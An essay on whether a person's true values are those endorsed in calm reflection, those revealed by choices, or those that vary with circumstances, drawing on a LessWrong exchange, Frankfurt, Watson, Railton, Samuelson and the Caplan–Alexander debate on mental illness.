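# Stated values, revealed choices and whether a person's true values can change

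## The question and the terms it needs

A person's true values are the things that really matter to that person, whether or not the person talks about them or acts on them. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about how to identify them, because people often profess one thing when they are calm and choose another in pain, in fear or under temptation. Many philosophers have given priority to the calm judgement. Economists have usually worked from choices, and psychologists have measured how far the two diverge. Another dispute is whether true values can change, or whether a person who seems to have changed has only found out what mattered all along. This dispute matters in practice, for example to a doctor whose patient refused an operation last year and begs for it today, because the doctor has to act on one wish or the other.

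### An exchange on LessWrong

A short argument in August 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about human rationality, contains most of what is in dispute. The member multifoliaterose had posted *Against Cryonics & For Cost-Effective Charity* (2010). Cryonics means freezing a body, or only the head, after death in the hope that later medicine can revive the person. Some members promoted cryonics as a way of doing good, but multifoliaterose thought buying it was more like buying a diamond necklace. Alcor, a cryonics provider, charged $150,000 to preserve a whole body, while GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that two health charities were saving lives for $1,000 per life. He didn't object to people buying cryonics if they recognised that they were doing it for themselves.

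One commenter pointed out that a heart transplant costs about as much, and asked whether that was selfish too. Multifoliaterose answered that a transplant lets the recipient keep being useful to others. When someone objected that many recipients are old and no longer very productive, he replied that if he were too debilitated to contribute anything worth the price of a new heart, he would prefer to decline it and have the money go to an effective charity.

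The argument then turned to multifoliaterose's true values. A critic told him that human beings care more about their own well-being than about other people's, and that he was making an error by leaving this out. Another reader asked whether the critic meant that multifoliaterose's values were wrong or only that most people did not share them. The critic meant instead that multifoliaterose was mistaken about his true values and should recognise that he was more selfish than he thought.

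In his defence, Multifoliaterose said he regarded what he says about his values in a neutral state as more representative of his true values than what he would say in distress. He conceded that if he actually needed the heart, he might very well take it, but if pushing a button now would commit him to declining it, he would push the button. Similarly, if he were in the middle of a year of torture and his torturers offered to stop for a while in exchange for 50 more years of torture later, he might accept, but he would bind himself beforehand to refuse if he could. Both are examples of precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalise an option that one expects to want later.

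The critic was not persuaded and replied, "What you would do has little bearing on what you should do." Someone with false beliefs about his own values could still bind himself to act on those beliefs.

Another reader raised a different objection. Multifoliaterose later called this reader "orthogonal", most likely meaning Orthonormal, a user he lists among his critics in a note added to the post. Orthonormal borrowed a distinction from the economist Robin Hanson. Roughly, Far values are the ones people express about remote or hypothetical matters, and Near values are the ones that motivate them when the matter is at hand. Declining the transplant was a Far value for multifoliaterose and probably not a Near one. Orthonormal often sided with Far values when the two conflicted, but did not think it accurate to call them the true values and discard Near values entirely.

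Multifoliaterose replied to Orthonormal that a person's values vary with time. He wrote that his true values were currently as he had described them, but would be very different under torture. He still mostly gave priority to his Far values, because he cared a great deal about coherence and noticed that his Near values had very little of it. He granted that someone under torture would have more urgent concerns than coherence. Another commenter warned him that people hold Far values partly to impress others, and are sometimes willing to wreck lives for values they have not thought through. Multifoliaterose then conceded that a person should strike some balance between Near and Far values.

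A reader in the thread who shared the resolve to decline the transplant suspected that a person who actually became ill would find reasons to decide otherwise. Multifoliaterose answered that he had meant to say what he thought he should do, rather than predict what he would do.

### Words, deeds, calm and heat

A woman might tell her sister on Sunday that she cares about her health and is done with cigarettes, then accept one at a party on Friday when she badly wants it.

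Her **stated values** are the things she tells others, or herself, are important to her. She has named health. Her **revealed preference** is the ranking of options that an observer infers from her choices, and an observer at the party would infer that she preferred smoking to refusing. On Sunday she was in a **neutral state**, in which a person is free of strong pain, fear, craving or anger and can reflect. On Friday she was in a **hot state**, in which pain, fear, craving, anger or arousal strongly drives choice.

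A **value** is a lasting view of what matters, whereas a preference ranks particular options. The smoker's preference about cigarettes reversed between Sunday and Friday, but we can't tell from the cigarette alone whether her view of health did too. At the party she may have believed that her health mattered as much as ever and smoked anyway, or she may have stopped caring for an hour or two. We can't be sure what she values from her remark on Sunday either, since she may have made it to please her sister.

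People can state values and make choices in both hot and neutral states. For example, multifoliaterose expected that in distress he would voice different values from the ones he was voicing on the forum. Pushing the button would be a choice made in a neutral state, and an observer could infer a preference from it just as from the cigarette.

Hanson's contrast between Near and Far is also different, because a person can weigh a purchase at hand (Near) without strong feeling and be furious about something remote (Far). This may be why multifoliaterose complained that he could not quite see Orthonormal's objection. He was defending calm against distress, while Orthonormal doubted judgements made at a distance, including calm ones.

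### Three questions behind the word "true"

People who argue about someone's true values may be arguing about what true values are, what counts as evidence of them, or which of two conflicting wishes should take priority. The thread contains all three kinds of dispute, and the participants rarely separated them.

To ask what values consist in is to ask what makes it true that a person values something. The critic sketched an answer, which he called still confused. In his view, people have many psychological drives and act on some balance of them. Getting from these drives to values in a stricter sense would require resolving all the conflicts between them. He tentatively assumed that this process is confluent, meaning that its result depends little on the order in which the person meets moral arguments. Another commenter doubted this because accepting an argument also changes the standards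 by which a person judges the next one, so a different order could lead to a different result. Whether or not the process is confluent, the sketch implies that a person's values could be something the person has never professed or acted on.

The question of evidence is how anyone, including the person concerned, could find out what his true values are. The critic thought that a person's belief about his own values is weak evidence when he would have some other reason to hold it. He thought this was true of altruism, because evolved drives incline people to think of themselves as altruists. He guessed that people value their own lives at least ten times as much as a random stranger's, and perhaps a thousand times as much. Somebody objected that people have knowingly given up their lives to offer a stranger a chance of survival. The critic attributed this to errors of judgement. He was asked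 in reply how he could tell bad judgement from unusual values, and how he knew more about these people's preferences than they did. By then he had discounted both what people say and, in these cases, what they do. Someone in the thread also asked what values are, and why we should believe they exist, if they don't influence behaviour.

Someone who judges people's values by their actions still has to decide which actions count. White, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, starts from a line in Sartre's play *No Exit*, in which the character Inez judges people by what they do. White's own example is Samantha, who would be disappointed in herself if she apologised when she was not in the wrong, and happy if she stood her ground. Some apologies are wholehearted and others come only after much prodding, so if Samantha gave in and apologised, an observer who recorded only the apology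 would miss something about her.

Which wish should govern is a practical question, and someone may have to answer it while the other two remain open. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) raises it about people in the later stages of dementia, who may lose their connection to things that used to be important to them. Many people think that someone choosing for another person should be guided at least partly by that person's values. When the person has dementia, whoever is choosing must first decide whether the former values still count.

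The transplant case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that multifoliaterose falls ill and asks for the heart he had said he would refuse. His doctor might believe that a person's true values are what they would endorse on calm reflection, and still treat the request as the best available evidence of what multifoliaterose would endorse. The doctor could reason that multifoliaterose was calm when he said he would refuse, but was wrong about himself because he had never faced the danger and wanted to win an argument.

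A second doctor might conclude from the earlier statement that the patient really does value the charity's work above his own survival, and still give him the heart, because a conscious adult may decide about his own treatment when the time comes. One commenter allowed for this view by separating personal morality from public enforcement. The selfless choice might be better, but in a liberal society a person should not typically need anyone's approval to choose otherwise.

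The opposite combination is also possible. Someone who thinks choices settle what a person values would conclude from the bedside request that multifoliaterose values his life more than the charity. They could still hold him to a refusal he had signed, much as courts hold people to contracts they later regret.

Taking the heart would benefit multifoliaterose and leave strangers worse off, so a critic can call the choice selfish and say that it shows what he is really like. In the torture case he is the one harmed, and fifty years of torture in exchange for a short rest is a terrible trade even by selfish standards. A friend who could block it could do so simply because it would be so bad for him, without any opinion about his true values. It is harder to say what pressing the button would prove.

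### Passing swings and lasting change

Multifoliaterose's remark that values vary with time could describe two different things. One is a swing that passes within hours, as when the smoker wakes on Saturday with the craving gone and ranks the options as she did on Sunday. The other is a change that lasts for years. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on Cardiff University's Open for Debate blog, gives everyday examples of the second. Someone who valued a life of action when young now puts the life of the mind first, and someone who used to prefer a variety of friendships now wants one intense, exclusive romance.

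Duration is only a rough guide to whether a shift in values is a swing or a lasting change. A better test is whether the earlier ranking returns once the condition that displaced it ends. The torture case needs this test because the torture lasts a year. If his wish for the bargain would vanish soon after the pain stopped, it was a swing, however long it went on. But if the torture permanently changed his view of what matters, that would be a lasting change, despite its dreadful origin.

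The distinction matters because appealing to calm reflection helps much more with swings than with lasting change. On Saturday morning the smoker can look back at Friday night from a neutral state, and she will judge it the same way on Sunday. The man who has turned from action to study was calm at both twenty and fifty, but his reflective judgements at those ages conflict, so telling him to trust the neutral state does not help him choose between them.

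People can also knowingly bring about a lasting change in their values, for instance by becoming parents. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) examines how to make such choices against the background of expected utility theory, economists' standard account of rational choice. Precommitment is a poor model for these decisions because it
guards against desires the person expects to reject later, as when a smoker throws away her lighter to resist a craving she expects to disown by morning. A prospective parent may expect to be glad of her new values for the rest of her life.

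### Three positions

On one view, a person's true values are the ones they endorse on calm reflection. On a rival view, true values are the ones the person's choices show, whatever the person says. On a third view, true values vary with circumstances, so the same person can have one set at ease and another in agony.

Defining a value as a lasting view of what matters need not rule out from the start the view that values vary with circumstances. If a person's outlook shifts in the same way every time severe pain returns, that pattern is itself lasting, and someone who thinks values vary with circumstances can count the pattern among the person's values.

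Multifoliaterose wrote things that fit two of the three. He relied on calm reflection when he treated his neutral state as the better guide to his true values, but he made true values depend on circumstances when he said that his would be different under torture. These claims are in tension. If a man under torture has different true values, and they are as much his as the calm ones, then the button would let his present values overrule his later ones rather than protect his true values from a lapse.

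## The case for calm reflection

Multifoliaterose could defend the button by denying that torture would give him different true values. He could say that he has one set of true values, which he can see when he is calm, and that pain would only stop him from acting on them. On this view, a person's true values are the ones he endorses on calm reflection. The way people talk supports this. After a quarrel, people say they didn't mean what they said in anger, but they hardly ever say that about what they said once they were calm. The smoker who wakes on Saturday wishes she had not been craving a cigarette the night before. At the party, she may have wished she had promised her sister nothing, but she probably didn't wish she had been craving a cigarette when she thought about her health.

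Defenders of the view have to explain why the calm judgement deserves this standing. The best-known explanations start with a person's attitudes to her own desires.

### Wanting to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt tried to explain what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Both animals and people have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for cases where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act.

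He then compares three addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt argues that by taking sides, this addict makes the desire to abstain "more truly his own" and withdraws from the craving, so he can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict is glad of his craving. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back if a desire to abstain ever overcame him. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

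Anyone who recorded only what these men do would infer the same preference for all of them. If Frankfurt is right, the record would leave out how each man regards his own desire. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do but differ in whether their actions express their selves. The smoker at the party may resemble either addict, depending on whether she minded wanting the cigarette.

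But Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form a second-order volition capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, so someone could side with a craving on a whim. Frankfurt also allows for conflict and self-deception among second-order desires. To get from his hierarchy to true values, a defender has to add that the person approves of the desire after thinking about it, which philosophers call **reflective endorsement**.

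### Watson's reply

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is itself only another desire. Adding it to a conflict adds one more competing desire without giving any of them special standing. A man might have two conflicting second-order desires and not care which wins, which would make him a wanton one level up. A third-order desire could settle the matter only if he cared about that one, and the same problem would arise at every higher level.

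Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He answered that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson and the philosopher Adrian Piper both found this arbitrary. Piper replied that nobody can simply decide whether questions remain. If the matter is unresolved, a discerning observer will keep asking, and a person who stops for lack of stamina has not given his last desire any authority.

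In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared the decision to stop reflecting on one's desires with the decision to stop checking a sum. Someone who has checked a sum and has no reason to suspect a mistake can stop without being arbitrary, because he expects further checks to give the same answer. This seems a good reply for people who really have checked. But then their grounds for being satisfied entitle them to stop, and the order of the desire matters much less.

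Watson starts his own proposal by separating wanting a thing from valuing it, which involves thinking it good. In his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither places any value on the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson also describes two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy is the more fulfilling life, but he counts what he gives up as a loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and sees no loss in abstaining. In most cases, a person places some value on what he wants, but wants it more strongly than its rank among his values would justify.

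Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that the person would articulate "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good and defensible life. This stops the regress in a different way. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only rarely which desires they would like to have. They can question any one of their values, but only by judging it against others they keep. If they set aside all their values at once, they would have no basis for judging any of them.

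On Watson's account, a calm person can value passion. Watson observes that we value some activities, such as dining and sex, only because we have appetites for them, and that we would think it a loss if tasteless capsules permanently removed our hunger. If someone calmly professes a value but is never inclined to act on it, even in suitable circumstances, Watson concludes that he doesn't hold it. A man raised to think divorce wicked may still feel averse to it after he stops seeing any reason to stay married, and Watson doesn't count that aversion among the man's values either.

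David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), kept closer to Frankfurt. He took valuing to be a kind of desire, since it has to be able to move us, and identified it with desiring to desire. His thoughtful addict desires the high but wishes he did not, and so does not value it. This definition also limits the regress. A student who only wishes she wanted to want to be brave has a third-order desire, so she wants to value bravery but does not value it yet. Watson could still ask why second-order desires should have this privilege. Lewis's best answer is that the definition fits how we use the word, as in the case of the addict, and that he claims no further authority for second-order desires.

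### What a better-informed self would want

Calm people can still be ignorant. A man might calmly want to drink from a glass of petrol that he believes is gin. For this reason, many philosophers define a person's values, or what is good for her, by what she would want under improved conditions, an approach called **idealisation**.

Lewis defined values in terms of valuing. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Richard Brandt, in a 1979 passage quoted by Murphy (1999), called a desire irrational if it could not survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts. He had in mind something like therapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind and sees which desires persist.

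Peter Railton treated the better-informed self as an adviser to the actual one. In his 1986 definition, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of thought. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, but a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith described an adviser who has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and who has also worked his desires into a coherent and unified set.

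The transplant case shows how Railton's method would work. It starts with multifoliaterose in a hospital bed, asking for the heart he had said he would refuse. We imagine a second version of him, with the same character and concerns, who knows everything relevant. This adviser knows how many years the operation is likely to add and how useful to others the patient would be in that time. He knows that the price of the heart would save about 150 lives by GiveWell's estimate, and whether refusing it would send that money to the charity. If an insurer is paying, the money may not go to the charity, and the heart would go to another patient.

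The adviser has to know vividly what it is like to lie awake short of breath and expect to die, and what it is like for parents to lose a child whom the money would have saved. Multifoliaterose did not meet Railton's conditions on the forum, where he was calm but had not experienced the illness. He does not meet them in the hospital either, because he now knows the illness well but is hardly thinking about the children.

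Next we remove the adviser's mistakes, so he neither assumes that a sick man can contribute nothing nor clings to the refusal because he once defended it in public. Finally we ask what he wants the patient to want, not what he would choose for himself, since he isn't the one dying. If he would want the patient to refuse, multifoliaterose described his true values correctly on the forum, however much he begs now. If he would want the patient to accept, the critic was right that multifoliaterose thought himself less selfish than he was.

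Nobody can carry out this procedure, so the doctor can't use it to decide what to do that afternoon. But it does clarify that multifoliaterose and his critic disagreed about how he would respond to facts that neither of them fully knew. Railton was defining what is good for a person, and it would be odd to conclude that refusing the heart is good for a man who dies as a result. To apply the method to values in general, we have to ask instead what the adviser would want to matter to the patient, whether or not the patient benefits.

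### Coherence and consciousness

Multifoliaterose's appeal to coherence is partly convincing. Someone who follows each urge will buy running shoes on Monday and cigarettes on Friday, partly undoing each choice with the next. If values are lasting views of what matters, we should expect them to fit together well enough to guide a person's life.

Still, coherence is easy to achieve before a person's values conflict in practice. Someone who has never had to choose between her mother's care and her own career can profess devotion to both without feeling any conflict. A thoroughly selfish man or a fanatic may also be coherent, so coherence doesn't favour multifoliaterose's altruism in particular. The desire for coherence is itself one of the things he cared about when calm.

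Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, offered another argument in 2009 by comparing two theories of why people act against their professed aims. Under what he called the Naive Theory, a drinker really wants to stop, but an unconscious force makes him drink anyway. Under the Cynic's Theory, which he associated with economists such as Bryan Caplan, the drinker really wants to keep drinking and professes otherwise to win respect. Alexander pointed out that people try methods against procrastination without telling anyone, and that dieters who are alone resist cupcakes or feel guilty about eating them. People seem to sincerely believe, at least consciously, what they profess, even if they evolved to believe such things because it impresses others.

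Alexander argued that once the Cynic accepts this, the theories agree about the facts. In both, the conscious mind determines what we say we want and the unconscious mind determines what we do. They differ only over which preference to call real. He sided with the conscious mind because he thought only it was potentially rational, took account of morality and had experiences.

This is a reason to side with the conscious mind against the unconscious, but hot states can be conscious too. The smoker feels her craving, and the man under torture feels almost nothing but pain. If a part of the mind deserves sympathy because it can feel, his plea for relief deserves a good deal of it. Alexander's appeal to reason is stronger, since a person in agony can seldom weigh a short rest against 50 years. It supports the calm view to the extent that calm people reason better.

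### Who decides what is neutral?

An addict who has just taken his drug and an addict who has been sober for a year are both free of craving, but they may give opposite answers when asked whether the drug is worth it. We have to decide which of them is in the neutral state without basing the choice on whose answer we prefer. Comfort can also distort judgement by making other people's suffering, or one's own future suffering, seem unreal.

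The most promising reply is to let the person's own standards decide. Most people already have views about when to trust themselves, and would not want to sign a contract while drunk or resign in a rage. The argument is circular if they hold those standards only when calm, but people often keep them even in the hot state. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, hates his addiction even while it is overpowering him. Watson describes another useful sign, which is that sometimes a desire makes its object seem worthwhile only while the desire lasts, and both before and afterwards the person thinks she should guard against it. These replies don't cover everyone. A man under torture may insist that calm people don't know what they are talking about. To answer him, a defender of calm reflection has to require, as Railton does, that the adviser know vividly what the torture is like.

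Calm people also deceive themselves. Robison-Green (2021), in *Human Identity, Animal Identity, and Reflective Endorsement*, describes Mark, who thinks of himself as a writer but has written nothing since college. He spends his weekends making furniture, yet it never occurs to him that he is a woodworker. She also describes Janet, a ruthless businesswoman who looks inward, finds her ruthlessness alien and disgusting, and endorses a picture of herself as someone who loves her neighbour. Afterwards, Janet keeps taking advantage of people. Robison-Green concludes that we learn more about ourselves from what we reliably do than from what we endorse.

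Watson can exclude both, because he requires a moment without self-deception and values that have some influence on conduct. This reply works, but it means we need to look at Mark's weekends to know whether his reflection was honest. It also doesn't exclude cases in which the reflection is honest but bad. The usual example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps a runaway slave while sincerely believing that doing so is wrong.

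### Can one adviser know it all?

The fully informed adviser must know what different lives are like from the inside to compare them. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that one person could hold all this knowledge at once. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community such as the Amish is not knowing what the alternatives are like. An adviser who has already sampled city life can't have that experience, and one who starts with the Amish life will see the city as an outsider. The adviser might instead live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories together at the end, but Sobel saw no reason to trust the adviser's reaction to such a shock.

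Connie Rosati raised a related worry in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Acquiring all this experience would change a person's character, and what moves her depends on her character. The adviser may therefore be so unlike the person she advises that it is unclear why the adviser's wishes should count.

A defender of idealisation can require less than full information. An adviser who knows about dehydration can correct Lonnie's craving without having lived a thousand lives. In the transplant case, the adviser has to understand serious illness and what the charity achieves. People already compare two options at a time in light of the relevant facts, though imperfectly, when they talk to patients who have had the operation. This supports idealisation as a way of correcting particular errors, but not the claim that one fully informed self would hold a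 complete set of true values.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what justifies appealing to improved conditions, such as calm reflection. We trust someone with a good watch over someone who guesses the time because the time doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and the watch tracks it. Someone who thinks that our responses create value can't justify improved conditions this way, because on their view there is no independent fact about value to track. Enoch suspected that philosophers add these conditions only to avoid embarrassing results.

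The natural reply is that our desires are already for things as they really are. The man who reaches for the petrol wants gin, so correcting him serves a desire he already has. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher sympathetic to idealisation, accepts this for simple mistakes, such as when a man wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot without feelings. But he argues that idealisation usually has to do much more than correct such mistakes, because people start with conflicting attitudes and the procedure is supposed to turn them into consistent values. A man who wants both to save lives and to buy a grand piano may not be making any factual mistake.

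Different courses of reflection could then lead to different conclusions. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too thinks it would corrupt him, but after reading it he would think it had opened his eyes. Full information seems to require reading the novel, but his present values may not settle whether his reflection should include it. The disagreement on LessWrong about whether the order of moral arguments affects the result was about the same difficulty.

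Smith hoped that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, which would remove the problem, but he could offer this only as an expectation. A more modest reply is that if nearly every reasonable course of reflection leads a person to care about her children, then that is one of her true values, even if those courses lead to different views on how much she should give to charity. On a question like that, she has no settled true value and will have to make up her mind. I think most defenders of reflection should accept this, even though it means giving up the idea that calm reflection always discovers an answer.

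### Commitments a person keeps

In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches starts from commitments that people actually have rather than from hypothetical selves. His example is Joe, who cares about his health and has to choose between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Some economists deny that Joe has an inner rational agent whose preference could be the true one. DesRoches replies that Joe needs only an ordinary capacity to deliberate and a value commitment. A value commitment is an attitude that Joe believes he has good reason to hold, that engages his feelings, and that stays fairly stable across situations. Joe's choices express what DesRoches calls **values-based preferences** when they fit a plan grounded in such a commitment.

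If Joe is myopic, he plans to eat fruit but takes the cake when it tempts him. If he is sophisticated, he foresees this and drinks a litre of water beforehand to dull the craving, which works but is unpleasant. If he is resolute, he sticks to the plan without the water. DesRoches thinks Joe should be resolute, because he then gets the fruit without the discomfort.

DesRoches also strengthens the appeal to coherence. Suppose Joe faces the choice 100 times. Whenever the cake is in front of him, he wants cake this time and fruit every other time. If he takes the cake each time, he will eat 100 slices. Yet even with the cake in front of him, he prefers 100 pieces of fruit to 100 slices of cake. Always choosing cake therefore leaves Joe worse off by the standards of both his tempted self and his calm self, so a critic can't accuse DesRoches of simply taking the calm self's side.

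DesRoches doesn't require Joe to eat fruit every time. A healthy plan may have room for some cake, and Joe may reconsider and give up the commitment altogether. Joe may also depart from the plan when a desire is strong enough to pass a threshold, an idea DesRoches takes from the philosopher David Gauthier. A desire passes the threshold if Joe, at the moment of choice, would be willing to act on every desire of that strength. He then makes no mistake by his own standards if he gives in.

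The transplant is harder to fit into this scheme because it happens only once, so it can't be compared with 99 other choices. A dying man might also say sincerely that he would act on any desire as strong as his wish to live. He could then, by DesRoches's test, accept the heart without error and still be committed to the charity. This makes the account more humane than a rule that people must always follow their calm plans, but it also lets a strong enough hot desire sometimes override the plan.

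### Values that other people instilled

Even a stable commitment may have come from someone else. Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, argues that expressing oneself takes more than expressing one's deepest values, because those values may not be one's own. His example is Hana, whose parents and community controlled her upbringing. In one version of the story, she marries into an abusive family and obeys them for years out of fear, and the life they choose for her shapes her character and values. When she gets a chance to leave, she looks inward for a way to decide and finds only the character and values they shaped. Telling her to look deeper doesn't help, because she no longer holds the values she had when she was young, and there may be nothing left of her earlier self.

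Mortimer turns this into a paradox. A person must have an authentic self to act authentically, but she must already have acted authentically to shape that self. Children begin with neither, since they depend on others for everything, so it seems nobody could ever become authentic. He traces the paradox to the assumption that the self is purely individual. If other people partly make up a person's self, a child can act authentically by relying on those who love her, and Hana can do so by thinking through her decision with the case worker who has become her friend.

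A defender of calm reflection could accept the story about Hana without accepting that other people are literally parts of her. A value learned from a parent can still survive years of honest examination, but Hana lacked the safety and self-trust to examine her values. On this reading, a quiet room is not enough to put her in a neutral state, and reflection may also require talking to the case worker. Mortimer would say that this treats the friend as a mere aid to Hana's thinking, when relying on the friend is already a way for Hana to express who she is.

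## The case for choices

Mark, the would-be writer who spends his weekends making furniture, might reflect calmly for an hour and still say that writing is what matters to him. His friends have watched him at the workbench for years and have good reason to doubt it. They rely on the rival view that his choices show his true values.

One argument for this view is that people can state a value without giving anything up. When multifoliaterose announced on a forum that he would decline a new heart, he lost nothing and may have won some admiration. If he had needed a heart and declined it, he would have died. Readers could learn little from his announcement, because someone who didn't mean it could have posted the same thing. Far fewer people would actually refuse the heart unless they meant it.

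Choices also show how much a person values one thing compared with another. A father can say without contradiction that he cares about both his work and his daughter, but she still won't know whether he will leave a meeting to see her school play. The critic on LessWrong guessed how many times more highly people value their own lives than a stranger's. Hardly anyone has put a number on this for themselves, but people reveal something about it whenever they decide how much to give away.

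Strictly, these arguments favour evidence that involves sacrifice, and not every deed does. A billionaire who pays for a hospital wing with his name on it may give up very little, while a believer who confesses her faith to her persecutors risks her freedom or her life. Even a choice that involves great sacrifice is poor evidence of a person's values if she misunderstood what she was choosing or couldn't help choosing it.

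### What a shopper's purchases reveal

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the idea its most exact form. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that buyers got from goods, but nobody could observe utility. In a 1938 article in *Economica*, Samuelson proposed starting instead from what people buy at given prices. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another. Under his rule, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, she must never buy the second basket when she could have afforded the first.

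In this example, a shopper who breaks the rule buys packets of tea and coffee at prices that change from week to week.

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Cost of 1 tea and 3 coffees | Cost of 3 teas and 1 coffee | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | £7 | £5 | 1 tea and 3 coffees |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | £5 | £7 | 3 teas and 1 coffee |

We can't explain her choices by saying that she likes the two baskets equally, because each week she spent £7 when the other basket cost only £5. In the first week, she bought one tea and three coffees when her £7 would also have bought three teas and two coffees. She must have liked her basket at least as much as that one, and if she always prefers having more, she must have liked it better than three teas and one coffee. In the second week, she bought three teas and one coffee when £7 would also have bought two teas and three coffees,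 so by the same reasoning she liked her basket better than one tea and three coffees. This reverses her first preference, so no single ranking fits both purchases.

Her purchases don't show why she chose as she did. She may have misread a price in one of the weeks, or stopped liking coffee in between. She bought mostly the more expensive drink in both weeks, so she may also have a habit of judging quality by price, or of serving guests whatever costs most. Her receipts would be the same in each case, so an observer would have to ask her which was true.

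Obeying the rule also doesn't show that a shopper is choosing well. Someone who never buys tea because she wrongly believes it will damage her heart can obey the rule all her life. Samuelson wanted a theory of demand, so this needn't have worried him, but it should worry anyone who hopes to infer a person's true values from her purchases.

Another economist, Murray Rothbard, objected even to comparing the two weeks. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), he argued that an act reveals how a person ranks the options only at the moment of acting. The two purchases conflict only if the shopper's ranking stayed the same from one week to the next, and Rothbard saw no reason to assume that it did. The shopper could have been consistent each week and changed their mind in between.

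Rothbard's caution removes the conflict, but it also makes values hard to infer, because a value has to last. If multifoliaterose pushed the button and later begged for the heart, each act would reveal his ranking at the time, and neither ranking would be truer than the other. To infer a value, someone has to look at many acts and assume that something behind them stayed the same. Mark's friends reasonably do this, but they also rely on knowing that nobody pays him for the furniture.

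### The gun-to-the-head test

Bryan Caplan, one of the economists Alexander associated with the Cynic's Theory, applied economists' thinking about choice to mental illness in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006). He built on the work of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Szasz meant that psychiatrists who diagnose strange behaviour are making an ethical judgement rather than a medical one. Caplan restated this using the economist's distinction between preferences, which are what a person wants, and constraints, which limit what she can do. Influenza tightens a person's constraints, since she can't walk as far in a day as when healthy. Caplan argued that an alcoholic can do what other people can do, but has an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, including his career and family.

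For doubtful cases, Caplan proposed a "Gun-to-the-Head Test", which asks whether we could change someone's behaviour purely by changing his incentives. If a drinker would stop at gunpoint, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to, whereas no threat will make a paralysed man walk. Milder incentives also change behaviour, Caplan argued, since studies normally find that people take less of a hard drug when its price rises, and many heavy users of alcohol and drugs will abstain in return for a moderate payment. He accepted that people with Alzheimer's disease are constrained, and claimed only that a large part of what we call mental illness is unusual preference.

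Many drinkers say they want to stop. Caplan suggested that expressing regret is an excellent way to avoid blame and punishment. In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, his 2020 reply to a critique by Alexander, he added that such people need not be engaged in elaborate deception. For example, we routinely say we can't come to a party when we mean we don't want to.

Alexander had made that critique in 2015 in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He described Alice, who has ADHD and depression, and Bob, an executive who has the flu. Both miss work, can't concentrate and spend their evenings in bed, and both would like to be active. Caplan would say that Alice has unusual preferences and Bob faces a constraint, though they behave the same way. Alexander also described a typical alcoholic who quits drinking and attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three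 years. Then, on one very bad day, he gets drunk. He is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself, and afterwards he returns to the meetings.

This last case is a problem for anyone who infers values from choices, because going to the meetings was also a choice, and a demanding one. An observer who counts the binge and ignores about 450 meetings has already decided which of the man's acts express his values. Caplan answered that people often feel inner conflict and remorse, as Judas did after betraying Jesus, and that this doesn't make them ill. That may be right, but a healthy man can still do something he doesn't value.

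Caplan replied to the comparison with flu that illness reduces what Bob can do as well as what he wants to do. Caplan had tried lifting weights while ill and found that he could lift less. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, answered that nobody who complains of flu is complaining about lost strength. He also described having shingles, which made him itch violently without a visible rash. With a gun to his head, he would have stopped scratching, though he would still have suffered, so by Caplan's test he merely had a new preference for scratching. Someone with a migraine would likewise go to a loud party if the alternative was death. Caplan could say that the migraine is the pain itself, which no threat can remove, but then Alexander could say the same about a depressed person's sadness.

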